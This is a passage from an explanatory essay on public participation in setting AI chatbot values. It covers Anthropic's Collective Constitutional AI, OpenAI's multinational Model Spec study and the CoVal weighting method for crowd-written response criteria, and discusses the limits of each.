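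People disagree about roles too, which weakens this proposal. Everyone may agree that a good assistant should be honest and considerate, but that doesn't settle what it should say about the dying grandmother. "General-purpose assistant" is also about the vaguest role one could choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the norms. They also expect many AI systems with different norms, which would reduce how much everyone has to agree on. For example, a religious community could have a chatbot that follows the community's norms, within limits that others also accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any one part.

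The philosopher Iason Gabriel defended a related position in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale summarise him as arguing that choosing values for AI is more a political problem than a metaphysical one, so people should ideally choose the principles through a fair and democratic process. Nobody then has to prove which side is right about guardrails. People who lose the argument may still accept the outcome if they had a fair say and could hope to change it later.

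In a small experiment reported in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) asked 500 Americans about the values behind their views on three deliberately divisive prompts, then combined those values into a shared guide for a chatbot. 89% of participants considered the result fair. However, they were judging a process they had just taken part in, and they did not go on to use a chatbot built on the guide.

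### Letting the public set the rules

Anthropic trains its chatbots partly on a *constitution*, a list of principles that a language model uses to judge responses. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in AI, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write one. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the sample roughly matched US adults in age, gender, income and location. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own.

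Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with the company's constitution in some areas and differed in others. Anthropic then trained a model on the public version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the first language model tuned on principles the public wrote together. The exercise shows that a company can turn public votes into a working chatbot. But all the participants were American, and agreement on rules can hide disagreement about cases. Two people can both vote for a rule against harmful responses and still disagree about whether the book on suicide methods was harmful.

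OpenAI's 2025 study avoided that problem by asking about particular responses. Its participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, with about a third in the US. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, with four responses to each prompt. OpenAI had a model write three of the responses to represent different opinions on how best to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

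Agreement with the Model Spec was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. But the model that applied the Spec had been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the 80% agreement may reflect that training rather than the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges this. Comparing the results with rankings made by the same model without the Spec would help to separate the two effects.

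OpenAI had a researcher read the participants' rankings and explanations and propose changes to the Spec. Separately, it used a language model to search for patterns of disagreement, draft new wording and test whether that wording brought rankings based on the Spec closer to people's. The researcher picked up subtler points, such as how participants would want a chatbot to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reviewing responses this way would be hard with many more people.

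OpenAI then adopted some proposals as clarifications or updates, deferred others, and rejected some for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its reasons for caution include risks that participants couldn't have considered when judging single prompts. For example, a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation, and people had judged erotic content without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence. These concerns are sensible, but they also mean that participants had only an advisory role in OpenAI's decisions. The researchers concentrated on widely shared wishes, so the process was least able to help where people were most divided. They also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

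In *CoVal*, a January 2026 follow-up, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues looked more closely at the reasons for disagreement. They used criteria that the same participants had rated for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants saw six criteria and could write more. After the researchers removed unusable entries, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, each weighted by

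average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and divide by the highest possible score. A criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people has a weight of 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also has a weight of 10, because nobody else saw it. The score is therefore not a count of how many people want something, and one enthusiast can matter as much as 16 people who mildly agree.

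In a test with 982 people and new responses to 140 of the prompts, the response with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's average order on about 75% of pairs. Both results can hold because a score can match the crowd's average order even when many individuals prefer the other response.

CoVal comes in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the response gives arguments on both sides, and another is that it takes a clear, one-sided stance. Both have positive average ratings. The shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that a single response can meet all at once, and for this question it keeps the one about giving arguments on both sides.

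Another prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The full version includes one criterion against unrequested moral or religious commentary and another favouring Islamic context. The shorter version drops both but calls for a mention of gender equality, which the user hadn't asked about. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Its scores matched the crowd's order slightly more often than those of the full version, 76% against 75%, so removing the conflicts didn't seem to reduce agreement with the crowd. But the test compared both versions with the crowd's average order, and agreement with that average could stay the same even if the shorter version served a minority much worse.
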